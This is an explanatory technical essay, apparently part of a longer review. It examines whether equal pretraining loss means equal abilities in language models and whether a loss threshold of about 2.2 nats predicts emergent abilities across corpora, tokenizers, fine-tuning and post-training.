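A loss threshold can hold for every model only if models with equal loss have roughly equal abilities. Liu, Xie and colleagues at Stanford University found exceptions in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), more than a year before Du and colleagues proposed a loss threshold. They trained models with almost identical pretraining loss whose scores on the same task differed by several percentage points.

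### Equal loss in artificial languages

Nobody knows the minimum possible loss on real text, so Liu and colleagues produced their own text with three random generators whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. This gave them the minimum loss for each kind of text. Like BERT, their models predicted a hidden token from the words on both sides of it rather than predicting the next token, but the loss has the same form.

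The researchers called it the saturation regime when a model's predictions match the true probabilities. All saturated models have the same loss, the lowest possible. To compare them, the researchers mostly used linear probing. They froze each model and trained a simple classifier to predict the answer to a test question from the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token.

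Making the models larger after the loss had stopped improving still raised the scores:

| How the text was generated | Minimum loss | Test | Gain from larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random grammar that builds sentences as trees | 3.196 | Identify the category of a phrase | 6.9 points |
| A hidden Markov model, which passes through unseen states and emits a token at each | 3.758 | Identify the tenth unseen state | 4.5 points |
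| Sampling from a small OPT model, using only 2,000 common tokens | 1.865 | Judge whether a sentence answers a question | 2.0 points |

Longer training had a similar effect. A 41-million-parameter model kept improving at a grammar task after its loss had levelled off, and a 235-million-parameter model did the same on the OPT text.

The third method was to change the training algorithm. The researchers lowered the loss as usual, but also adjusted the model so that a classifier trained on its representations would do badly. They compared the result with a normally trained model of the same size and with an imaginary "lookup table", whose representations are just the correct probabilities for each token.

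| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training against the tests | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

Task A asks for the grammatical category of a whole sentence, and task B asks for the category of half a sentence. The first two losses differ by 0.002, and even a difference that small could come from one model having a skill the other lacks. But the lookup table has the lowest loss and also the lowest scores, so higher loss can't explain its poor performance. Although no developer would train a model against the tests or build a lookup table, these two cases show that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal performance. The results for model size and training length show that ordinary training can also produce models with equal loss and different performance.

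A model's shape may also affect its abilities. Liu and colleagues cite *Scale Efficiently* (2021), in which Tay and colleagues found that a deep, narrow Transformer did better than a shallow, wide one with the same pretraining loss. Depth is the number of layers that process the text in turn, and width is the number of values each layer computes per token. Du and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed architecture, which may exclude such comparisons. But developers usually change depth and width when they make a model larger, so an effect of shape could be mistaken for an effect of size.

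### Why might one minimum be better than another?

A large network can make the same predictions with many parameter settings. Liu and colleagues propose that training tends to find the flatter ones, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss only slightly, and that these settings are more useful for other tasks.

They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, Tr(H), which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter. Suppose someone adds a small independent random amount, with variance s², to every parameter of a model at its minimum loss. The loss then rises on average by about

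½ × s² × Tr(H)

On a third grammar task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and scored 55.7%. The model trained against the tests had a trace of 19.3 and scored 50.2%. The same random disturbance would therefore raise the second model's loss about 2.4 times as much as the first's.

Training can keep moving towards flatter settings after the loss stops falling. Because text is unpredictable, even a perfect model is surprised by individual tokens, and each one pushes the parameters slightly. These pushes are largest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. Liu and colleagues prove that, for ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a very small learning rate, the parameters drift along the set of minimum-loss settings according to

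dθ/dt = −¼ × ∇Tr(H)

where θ stands for the parameters, t is rescaled training time, and the gradient ∇ is taken only along that set. In words, the model moves in whichever direction lowers the trace fastest without raising the loss. In a test of this prediction, the trace fell after the loss had converged, and accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the grammar data and 4.0 on the hidden Markov data.

A small network can be copied into a larger one without changing its predictions, so the larger network has all the small one's solutions available and others, some of which may be flatter. In one comparison of model sizes on the grammar data, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5% as the models grew.

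These results fit the explanation but don't establish that flatness causes better performance. The researchers prove a link only in a very simple case, a one-layer network that fills in a missing bracket in a balanced string. The network can do this by counting left and right brackets or by combining many random features. Both solutions have zero loss, but counting is the flattest solution, and it also works on unbalanced strings.

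### Does the reply from Du and colleagues still hold?

Du and colleagues argue that these results may not apply to large language models, because such models are far from their minimum loss and researchers usually test them by prompting, without the further training that probing or fine-tuning involves.

The first reason still seems to hold even though developers now train models for much longer, because training a small model for longer doesn't bring it to saturation. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula puts Du and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model 0.44 nats above the floor after 3 trillion tokens, mostly because it is small. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would be 0.13 nats above the floor, or 0.08 with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted. The normally trained model in the grammar experiment was 0.008 above its minimum. The comparison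 is rough because the losses are for different text, but even very large models seem to be some way from the regime that Liu and colleagues studied.

That does not show that models further from the minimum loss agree with each other. If anything, they can differ more. Two saturated models must give the same probabilities on text like their training data, but models A and B in the earlier invented example had different skills despite having equal losses.

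The second reason is stronger, at least against the saturation experiments. Prompting uses only a model's predictions, and saturated models make the same predictions, so they would have to give the same answers on text like the training data. The differences Liu and colleagues found are in the models' internal representations, where prompting can't detect them.

But prompts are often unlike the training data. An exam prompt may string together several unrelated questions and answers, which few web pages do. Models that make similar predictions on ordinary text could make different ones on such a prompt. Liu and colleagues mention a possible example from *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), in which larger models were better at learning a task from examples in the prompt than smaller models with similar perplexity. That study also used artificial data,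 but it tested the models by prompting, so the second reason does not apply to it.

Du and colleagues' reply therefore explains why the probing results don't contradict their curves. It doesn't give a reason to expect the curves to coincide, so evidence for that expectation has to come from experiments on more realistic text.

### Evidence that loss is enough before fine-tuning

Developers are running short of high-quality text, so some train on the same documents several times or have another model paraphrase them. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) examines how much this extra text is worth and whether models trained on it have the abilities their loss suggests. For example, a model could reach a low loss by learning facts from repeated documents without getting better at reading comprehension.

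The models had 14 million to 600 million parameters. The researchers began with up to 30 billion tokens of fresh text and added up to 120 billion more by repeating that text or paraphrasing it as questions, tables and other formats. They measured the loss on documents held out of training, because repeating text would make the training loss misleadingly low.

Qin and colleagues plotted average accuracy on five tests against held-out loss and found that models of all sizes fell on a single curve, whether their extra text was repeated or paraphrased. The tests cover reading comprehension, science questions and choosing or predicting how a passage continues. Each test also gave a single curve on its own. They conclude that loss predicts abilities regardless of how a model was trained. They say this holds for every training setting, but their captions mention only runs with repeated or paraphrased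 text, so it is less clear how closely runs on fresh text alone followed the same curve.

The agreement is more impressive because paraphrasing changes the style of the training text. Training on many question-and-answer pages gave models no obvious advantage at answering questions beyond what their loss implied, although one might expect it to. But the researchers judged the agreement by eye and did not report how far the points lie from the curve. When scores span a wide range, a difference of a point or two at equal loss could go unnoticed.

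Their experiment does not test for a loss threshold. Accuracy on GSM8K was close to zero at these model sizes, so the researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the reference solution, in bits per byte. That score can improve smoothly even if the model never solves a problem, so similar scores don't show that the models would start solving problems at the same loss.

#### A regularity with a name

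In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use "perplexity-capability correspondence" for the general pattern that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same perplexity. They take it mainly from earlier work, which found that architecture and tokenizer matter little when the data is fixed.

Some researchers assume that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, because this lets them compare model designs with little compute. If loss determines every ability, a design that reaches each loss with less compute also needs less compute to reach each ability, including abilities that nobody can predict. Researchers can then choose the better design by comparing only the losses of models too small to have the abilities of interest. If the assumption is false, a design could reach a lower loss and still produce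 a less useful model.

An appendix illustrates the pattern with models trained on educational web pages. The study's models have about 4 million to 268 million parameters, and the researchers chose training settings such as learning rate, batch size and weight decay at random. In some experiments they also randomised the architecture, using 2 to 48 layers. When they plotted scores against loss, the models lay along one curve for each task. Some curves were noisy, and not all rose steadily as loss fell.

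This goes further than comparing a few models of standard design, because many settings varied at once. It is also relevant to Tay and colleagues' result, because the points followed a common curve even though depth and width varied. Both findings could be right, since Tay and colleagues fine-tuned their models, while Lourie and colleagues tested theirs directly after pretraining.

The appendix also words the claim more cautiously than the main text. It describes models with the same loss as having a "similar conditional distribution" of abilities, rather than the same abilities. On that reading, two models with the same loss can score differently on a particular task, as long as scores at that loss vary in the same way across sizes and designs. This weaker claim is still enough for choosing a design that will be better on average.

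Models this small also provide little evidence about abilities that appear late. The study's six multiple-choice tests included MMLU, but even Du and colleagues' 28 smaller models, all larger than these, stayed close to chance on it. If every model is guessing, their scores all lie near 25% and form a single curve, whether or not models with the same loss have the same abilities.

Lourie and colleagues ran one direct check, on two designs that rescale values at different points inside the network. They chose tasks on which small models already beat chance, such as easy science questions, and both designs again followed a common trend. Using such tasks is a sensible way to check the correspondence before relying on it, but it excludes the tasks on which a threshold might appear.

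### Fine-tuning can reverse the order

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, changed one training setting and looked at what happened after fine-tuning. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. In the AdamW optimizer, the step subtracts

learning rate × λ × θ

from the parameters θ, in addition to the usual adjustment. The number λ sets the strength of the decay, and many developers use 0.1.

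The researchers trained models with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters at various values of λ, using the same training text within each group. They then fine-tuned each model on six sets of reasoning problems with worked solutions, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and tested it on new problems. They use "plasticity" to mean how well a model learns from this fine-tuning.

Stronger decay than the usual 0.1 gave the best results after fine-tuning in all five groups, although it didn't always give the lowest pretraining loss. The clearest example is a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, or 140 per parameter:

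| Weight decay | Pretraining loss | Average score before fine-tuning | Rank after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | 61% | 3rd |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | 60% | 1st |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | 56% | 2nd |

Of the three models, those with lower loss scored higher before fine-tuning, but the one with the lowest loss scored worst afterwards. The model with a decay of 1.0 overtook it despite having a loss almost 0.1 nats higher, which is a large gap for an account that puts the threshold at "about 2.2".

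The earlier scores are averages over five tests of common sense and science knowledge, while the ranks are for the reasoning problems, so the table doesn't show the same ability before and after fine-tuning. However, Han and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on those five tests and found that stronger weight decay helped on them too.

As Du and colleagues suggested in their reply, prompting and fine-tuning do seem to give different answers. In the groups trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the reported scores before fine-tuning differed by only about one point between decay settings, even though the models went on to learn differently. But the study weakens the other part of their reply. None of these models was likely to be near its minimum loss, and by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the one in the table would be nearly 0.6 nats above it, so the problem is not confined to saturated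 models on artificial text.

Similar to the earlier probing results, Han and colleagues also found that simple classifiers could identify a text's topic and sentiment more accurately from the representations of models trained with stronger weight decay. They suggest that fine-tuning is easier when a model already stores information in this accessible form, though they describe the evidence as correlational. There is stronger evidence that weight decay caused the improvement itself, because they varied only that setting and, for one group, checked the result across 27 combinations of fine-tuning settings.

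The 140-tokens-per-parameter group contained only four models, which limits the finding. The researchers also caution that a much lower loss may outweigh better plasticity in very large or heavily trained models. Across the groups, models with lower loss still tended to perform better after fine-tuning.

### Equal averages, equal scores and equal thresholds

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. The weakest claim is that models with equal loss have the same average score over a set of tests. A stronger claim is that they have the same score on each test. The third is that, on tests where models score at chance until late in training, they start to beat chance at the same loss.

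If the second claim held exactly at every loss, the other two would follow. Evidence for equal averages supports the third claim much less than it may appear to, because averaging shrinks a difference on any one test. Suppose one model starts to improve on MMLU at a loss of 2.20 and another at 2.15, and both then gain 78 points of accuracy per nat, as in the earlier straight-line illustration. At any loss below 2.15, their MMLU scores would differ by 3.9 points. If they scored the same on eleven other tests, their averages over all twelve would differ by only 0.3 points.

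The third claim could also be true without the second. Two models might start to score above chance at the same loss and then improve at different rates. They would have the same threshold, but a forecast of one model's score based on the other's would be wrong.

| Study | How the models were tested | Equal average | Equal score on each test | Equal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly linear probing | Evidence against | Evidence against | Not tested |
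| Tay and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Evidence against | Not clear | Not tested |
| Han and colleagues | After fine-tuning | Evidence against | Evidence against | Not tested |
| Qin and colleagues | Directly after pretraining | Evidence for | Evidence for | Not tested |
| Lourie and colleagues | Directly after pretraining | Not the focus | Evidence for, with some noise | Not tested |
| Du and colleagues | Prompting | Not the focus | Evidence for | Evidence for, from three large runs |

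The studies that found equal scores mostly tested models in different ways from the studies that found unequal ones. For pretrained models used without further training, the evidence favours roughly equal scores on each test, at least among fairly small models, but this finding does not extend to fine-tuned models.

The threshold claim still depends mainly on Du and colleagues' three large runs. The small-scale experiment on artificial recall provides some independent support, but it didn't deliberately vary depth, width or weight decay at a fixed size. The evidence from fine-tuning gives reason to suspect that these settings affect a model's abilities even when the loss is the same.

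A direct test would train several models of one size on the same text, varying only their shape, weight decay or random starting values, until each passed the threshold. Frequent checkpoints would show whether they all rose above chance at the same loss. The obstacle is the amount of compute required. In the earlier worked example, even the model that needed the least compute to reach a loss of 2.2 used more than a thousand times as much as one of Lourie and colleagues' 134-million-parameter runs. Researchers could do the test sooner on a simpler task that small models begin to solve part-way through training.

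## Does a loss threshold hold for other training data and after post-training?

Du and colleagues found the threshold of 2.2 nats per token with one tokenizer and one training corpus. Switching tokenizers changes the loss per token even if the model predicts text equally well. Different training text can also change which abilities a model has at a given loss. Post-training can then raise the model's scores.

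### The same predictions can give different losses

Suppose two models each assign the phrase "boiled the kettle" a probability of 0.001. One model's tokenizer keeps "kettle" whole, and the other's splits it into "ket" and "tle".

| Tokens | Probabilities | Loss per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| boiled / the / ket / tle | 0.02, 0.5, 0.125, 0.8 | 1.73 | 0.59 |
| boiled / the / kettle | 0.02, 0.5, 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.59 |

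The two models predict the phrase equally well, but one has a loss below 2.2 and the other has a loss above it. A model that splits "kettle" into "ket" and "tle" can easily guess "tle" after "ket", which lowers its average loss per token. Longer tokens leave fewer easy guesses, so the average is higher.

Converting the losses to bits per byte removes the difference:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

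The phrase has 17 bytes, one for each letter and space, so both models get 0.59. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) similarly splits bits per character into the loss per token and a factor for the tokenizer. Bits per character and bits per byte are nearly equal for English but not for Chinese, where a character usually takes three bytes.

If the tokens in Du and colleagues' corpus averaged 4 bytes, their threshold would be 0.79 bits per byte. With a tokenizer averaging 4.5 bytes per token, the same threshold would be about 2.5 nats per token.

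### Some text is easier to predict

Bits per byte doesn't correct for the content of the text. Code is much more predictable than ordinary prose, so a model trained on code can have a low loss without knowing much about anything else.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, measured how much the choice of corpus matters. They trained 88 models on each of six text collections, using the same tokenizer throughout. The models had 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers then looked for a formula that would convert one loss into another, and settled on

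L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are their estimated floors, and K and κ are fitted constants. The formula can link the losses of two models that have the same size and number of training tokens but different training text. It can also link one model's loss on its training text to its loss on a test. For tests, the researchers used the loss on the correct answer to each question, without showing the model the other options. The fitted curves still held reasonably well for models trained with 20 times as much compute as the largest in the fit.

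Their fitted constants let us calculate the training loss that corresponds to a given result on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose what happens next. The last column of the table shows this training loss for a HellaSwag loss of 3.0.

| Training corpus | Main content | Estimated loss floor | Training loss when HellaSwag loss is 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Web pages | 2.17 | 3.2 |
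| SlimPajama | Web pages, books and code | 1.97 | 2.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational web pages | 1.97 | 2.9 |
| SmolLM Corpus | Educational pages, synthetic textbooks and code | 1.53 | 2.6 |
| ProofPile 2 | Mathematics, scientific papers and code | 1.32 | 1.5 |
| StarCoder | Code | 0.85 | 1.0 |

A loss of 2.2 is almost the lowest possible on FineWeb, but a model trained on StarCoder, a code dataset, passes it early in training. Despite its lower loss, the model trained on code needs several hundred times as much compute as one trained on FineWeb-Edu to reach a HellaSwag loss of 3.0, by the same fits.

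Some abilities may have no loss threshold on some corpora. According to the fits, the lowest HellaSwag loss a model can reach is 2.12 if it trains on FineWeb-Edu and 2.48 if it trains on StarCoder. If an ability required a HellaSwag loss of 2.3, a model trained only on StarCoder would never gain it, however far its training loss fell.

#### A threshold in task loss may carry over better

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also compared losses with the share of questions that models got wrong. The relationship between training loss and errors was different for each corpus. But when they replaced training loss with the loss on the correct answers, models from all six corpora followed roughly the same trend on each test.

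This suggests that, at a given training loss, the training text mainly affects how well a model predicts the answers to a test. Among models with the same loss on those answers (the task loss), the training text has much less effect on accuracy. A threshold in task loss could therefore hold for several corpora even if the corresponding pretraining loss differs between them. It would not hold exactly, because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, and the trend was less consistent at high losses on some tests.

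The flat stretch does not seem to be specific to Du and colleagues' corpus. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that an ordinary power law fitted MMLU errors badly because weak models all performed at chance. The fit improved when they capped the predicted error at chance level, with a smooth transition instead of a sharp kink. They were not certain this was the right formula, and it may have worsened the fit on some easier tests.

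Their results also suggest why the threshold might depend on the corpus. For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, lowering the training loss from 2.6 to 2.5 lowers the loss on ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions, by about 0.24 nats. Lowering the training loss from 2.3 to 2.2 lowers the ARC-Easy loss by 0.38 nats. The researchers suspect that such questions resemble rare text in the corpus, which models learn late. If so, models trained on a corpus with more of that text should gain the ability at a higher overall loss.

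### Which parts of the training set-up matter?

Some corpora are easier to predict than others, but measuring every model on the same text would remove this problem. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) did this with more than 6,000 checkpoints, and the choice of training data still made a large difference.

The researchers trained Llama models, which are Transformers, and Mamba models, which are state-space models that read text by updating a running summary of what came before. Each model had up to about 420 million parameters and was trained on FineWeb-Edu, C4 or a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. The researchers also included published models of the GPT, Llama and Mamba types, the largest with 20 billion parameters.

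They measured each checkpoint's loss on five general text collections and on the correct answers to nine tests, including HellaSwag and MMLU. For each training set-up, they used up to 800 checkpoints to fit the kind of curve Brandfonbrener and colleagues had proposed. They then changed part of the set-up, such as the optimizer settings or the corpus, and checked whether the new models followed the old curve. When they compared tokenizers, they measured loss in bits per byte.

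Changing the corpus moved the curve by about 0.11 bits per byte on average. Changing the tokenizer, architecture, model size, optimizer settings or context length (how much text a model can process at once) moved it by 0.01 or less. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted the curve slightly.

The table illustrates this by comparing some of their models, each with about 420 million parameters, after about 8 billion training tokens. All figures are losses in nats per token.

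| Model | Training text | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

All four models predict FineWeb-Edu about equally well and have similar average test losses. But the models trained on C4 do better on HellaSwag and PIQA (questions about everyday physical tasks), and the models trained on the Pile do better on MMLU. The architecture makes little difference except on MMLU, where the two C4 models are 0.29 apart.

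Du and colleagues limit their claim to models with the same training corpus, tokenizer and architecture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results suggest that the corpus matters most. The claim may also hold across tokenizers if researchers measure loss in bits per byte, and it may extend from Transformers to at least one other architecture, Mamba. These results also support the earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities before fine-tuning.

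Some published models with 1.7 billion parameters may be exceptions, since they did not follow the expected curve. These models use weight tying, meaning they use the same table of numbers to read tokens and to predict them. The researchers suspect this is the cause but did not test it. The researchers also tried only two values of weight decay, 0.033 and 0.1, both weaker than the settings that helped models learn from fine-tuning.

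The study doesn't test whether accuracy starts to rise at a particular loss. A model's loss on correct answers can fall smoothly while its accuracy is no better than chance, as happened on ARC Challenge with the Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu. But if task loss determines accuracy in roughly the same way for all corpora, the results imply that accuracy would start to rise at about the same pretraining loss in Llama and Mamba, and at a different loss if the corpus changed.

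### Low loss without the ability to learn from examples

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, had found a more extreme effect of training data on ability. They studied in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, by training versions of HyperCLOVA, a mainly Korean language model, on different parts of its usual corpus. The versions in the table all have 1.3 billion parameters and use the same tokenizer and validation text, so their perplexities are directly comparable. KorQuAD is a set of questions about passages from Korean Wikipedia.

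| Training text | Perplexity | KorQuAD exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 152 | 50.7% |
| Online community posts | 171 | 3.1% |
| Question-and-answer site | 188 | 4.9% |
| Modu, a public collection of news, other writing and speech | 226 | 30.2% |
| Encyclopedias | 549 | 0.7% |
| Question-and-answer site and encyclopedias | 165 | 42.1% |
| Community posts and news | 154 | 9.0% |

The model trained on community posts has a loss 0.28 nats lower than the Modu model's, but it answers only a tenth as many questions correctly. It also had 14 times as much distinct text to learn from, so a shortage of text doesn't explain its poor score. No single loss threshold could separate the models in this table that can do the task from those that can't.

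Part of the mismatch comes from averaging over text that has little to do with the task. On the encyclopedia part of the validation text, the Modu model has a slightly lower perplexity, 136 against 142. But choosing more relevant text doesn't solve the problem, because the model trained only on encyclopedias has by far the lowest perplexity on that part, 73, and almost never answers correctly.

Training on two kinds of text together sometimes produced an ability that neither produced alone. Question-and-answer pages and encyclopedias gave very low scores separately but 42.1% together. Shin and colleagues connect this with the idea that a model learns to handle new tasks by having to predict many different kinds of text. Variety isn't always enough, since community posts and news together gave only 9.0%.

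During a single training run on the full corpus, perplexity and in-context learning did improve together, which matches what Du and colleagues found. This shows why agreement between checkpoints trained on one corpus is weak evidence about models trained on another. Shin and colleagues trained only one model on each corpus and used a single set of prompts for KorQuAD, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the difference between scores of 3% and 30% is unlikely to be noise.

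#### Why public models still show a strong correlation

Loss predicts benchmark scores fairly well across public models, even though they were trained on different corpora. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* reports correlations between bits per character and benchmark score of −0.881 for HellaSwag, −0.951 for TriviaQA and −0.890 for MMLU. The overall correlation across 31 models and twelve benchmarks was about −0.95.

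These results can be consistent with the others. Developers usually train general-purpose models on broad mixtures of mostly web text, which probably differ less from each other than blogs do from encyclopedias. The researchers also used separate text collections for knowledge, code and mathematics, so each loss was more relevant to the tests they compared it with.

Even when the correlation is strong, models with similar compression can also have quite different scores. If MMLU scores in such a group have a standard deviation of 12 points and a correlation of −0.89 with compression, predicting a score from compression still gives a typical error of about 5.5 points. That is accurate enough to separate weak models from strong ones, but not to find a threshold to within 0.1 nats.

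### Web-text loss is a poor guide to reasoning models

The correlation is much weaker for recent models post-trained for difficult reasoning. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared 18 such models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. The tests covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming contests and professional knowledge.

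The researchers measured each model's loss on 10 million tokens of FineWeb and checked how well that loss predicted the ranking of the models' test scores. The Spearman correlation, counted as positive when lower loss goes with higher scores, averaged 0.36. It ranged from 0.25 on three of the tests to 0.54 on SuperGPQA, which covers many academic subjects. With 18 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.47 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

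Patel and colleagues proposed an alternative based on expert solutions written by three other language models. They run the model being tested on each solution and compare its predictions with the expert's next token. They combine ten statistics, such as whether the expert's token was the model's top choice, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 measures.

| Method | Average correlation with test scores |
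|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| Best single measure on expert solutions | 0.54 |
| Combination of three measures | 0.78 |
| Trained combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

The comparison between 0.36 and 0.81 is somewhat biased towards the new method. The researchers trained the combination on scores from four of the six tests and 60% of the models, then evaluated it on the other two tests with all the models, including those used in training. The loss on web text was not trained on any test scores. The single measure is a fairer comparison, although the researchers also chose it by its performance on other tests.

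More relevant text alone doesn't explain the advantage. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ordinary loss on the expert solutions had a correlation of only 0.27, compared with 0.52 for loss on web text. When the researchers picked a single measure, they most often (32% of the time) picked whether the model's top prediction matched the expert's token, with extra weight on rare tokens. Most models can predict common words, so rare tokens such as technical terms better distinguish one model from another.

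These results don't directly test the loss-threshold account. Patel and colleagues measured loss after post-training, which can change how a model predicts web text, and the models were trained on different corpora. Patel and colleagues also don't mention converting the loss to bits per byte, so differences between tokenizers may have weakened the correlation. The results do show that web-text loss isn't a reliable way to choose between finished reasoning models.

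#### The measures in pretraining

Patel and colleagues also applied their measures to pretrained models, which is closer to Du and colleagues' setting. In one experiment, they ranked 25 training corpora using models with 4 million to 90 million parameters, to predict which would give the best scores in models with 1 billion parameters. The best measure put more than 85% of the pairs of corpora in the right order. Ranking the corpora by the small models' test scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

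In another experiment, they followed OLMo-3-7B, an open model, through pretraining. They fitted curves to its early checkpoints and used them to predict its accuracy on ten tests after about 18 times as much training. Predictions from web-text loss were off by 5.9 percentage points on average, and predictions from the new measures by 2.4. Loss gave better predictions on some tests, including ARC-Easy, where its error was 0.1 points and the new measures' error was 4.9. These errors depend partly on the shape of the fitted curve, so a large error doesn't necessarily mean that loss and accuracy were unrelated.

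### Post-training changes ability at a fixed pretraining loss

Pretraining loss can't account for an ability that improves after pretraining. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, rewarding it for correct final answers without first training it on worked solutions. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%.

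Du and colleagues' formula gives one level of performance for each pretraining loss. Here the same pretrained model performed at two very different levels, so its function f can only describe models that have had the same post-training, or models that have had none.

The example is weaker evidence against the threshold η because the pretrained model already scored far above chance on AIME. Answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get about 0.1% right. By Du and colleagues' definition, the ability had therefore emerged before reinforcement learning began, and post-training made it much more reliable.

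Post-training doesn't improve every ability equally. Patel and colleagues followed OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, through its post-training and left out SuperGPQA because the model hardly improved on it. On the other five tests, their chosen measures had an average correlation of 0.84 with accuracy.

#### Does pretraining loss still set a limit?

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers needs the model to succeed occasionally. With 16 attempts at a problem, a model that solves it 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success, while a model that solves it 0.01% of the time has a 0.16% chance. A model with a high pretraining loss may therefore gain almost nothing from training that greatly improves a model with a lower loss.

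This would create a second loss threshold, below which reinforcement learning starts to work. It could be higher than the threshold for ordinary test scores, because a success rate too low to show up on a test may still be enough to learn from. It would also depend on how many attempts the model gets and how hard the problems are. Starting with easier problems could help a weaker model.

A model trained on worked solutions doesn't first have to solve problems by chance. Several models in Patel and colleagues' comparison learned this way from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Patel and colleagues also cite Snell and colleagues, who used fine-tuning to shift the point at which an ability emerges in smaller models. A pretrained model's score when prompted is therefore not an upper limit on what the model could do with further training.

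Lower pretraining loss doesn't guarantee a better result after fine-tuning either. Isik and colleagues found that machine translation quality sometimes got worse while pretraining loss continued to improve.

Developers could test whether the 2.2 threshold still applies after post-training by giving identical post-training to checkpoints from one pretraining run, with losses on both sides of it. If the higher-loss checkpoints learned to solve GSM8K problems as well as the lower-loss ones, the threshold would only describe what a model can do when prompted. If their accuracy stayed near zero even after training on worked solutions, pretraining loss would be limiting what post-training can achieve.

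## Can loss thresholds predict an ability before it appears?

A developer who already knows that exam scores start to rise at a loss of 2.2 can use a scaling law to estimate which planned model will reach that loss. Discovering a threshold before any model has crossed it is much harder, because scores at chance level look the same whether improvement is about to start or will never start.

### Forecasting from a known threshold

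Researchers usually make a two-stage forecast. They estimate a planned model's loss from its size and training text, and then estimate its test score from that loss. Several versions appeared in 2024. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, worked with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three text collections. Their procedure has three steps:

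1. Fit a formula for loss to the smaller models, L = E + (a × M^g + b × M^−g) × C^−g. Here C is training compute, M is the number of training tokens per parameter, and the other letters are fitted constants. This is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula rewritten, on the assumption that size and data have the same exponent.
2. Fit a formula for the share of wrong answers, ε − k × e^(−γL), where ε, k and γ are also fitted constants.
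3. Put the planned model's compute and tokens per parameter into the loss formula, and the resulting loss into the formula for wrong answers.

Using the loss formula and five models with at most 411 million parameters, the researchers predicted the losses of two runs that took about 300 times as much compute. Both predictions were within 0.7% of the actual loss. The runs trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 900 billion tokens and a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens.

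Predicting test scores took more compute. The researchers had to add a 1.4-billion-parameter model to the fit. That model accounts for about 90% of the compute behind the forecast, and with it they could extrapolate only about 20-fold. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the RedPajama collection, the predicted average over 17 tasks was off by 0.05%, compared with 10.64% without the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

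Individual tasks were much less predictable than the average. The table gives the relative error in the predicted share of wrong answers for 6.9-billion-parameter models.

| Training text | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | OpenBookQA (science questions) | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 80% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 26% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 0.05% |
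| RefinedWeb | 82% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 2.9% |

The averages are probably so accurate because errors on different tasks partly cancel out, which doesn't help someone worried about one particular ability.

The choice of tasks also favours the method. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. This excluded MMLU and any other task on which small models only guess. They report that adding such tasks doesn't invalidate their results, which makes sense as long as the scores stay flat, since a constant is easy to predict. Their formula also has no threshold, because the share of wrong answers approaches ε as loss rises but never quite levels off.

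#### What happens with all 46 tasks

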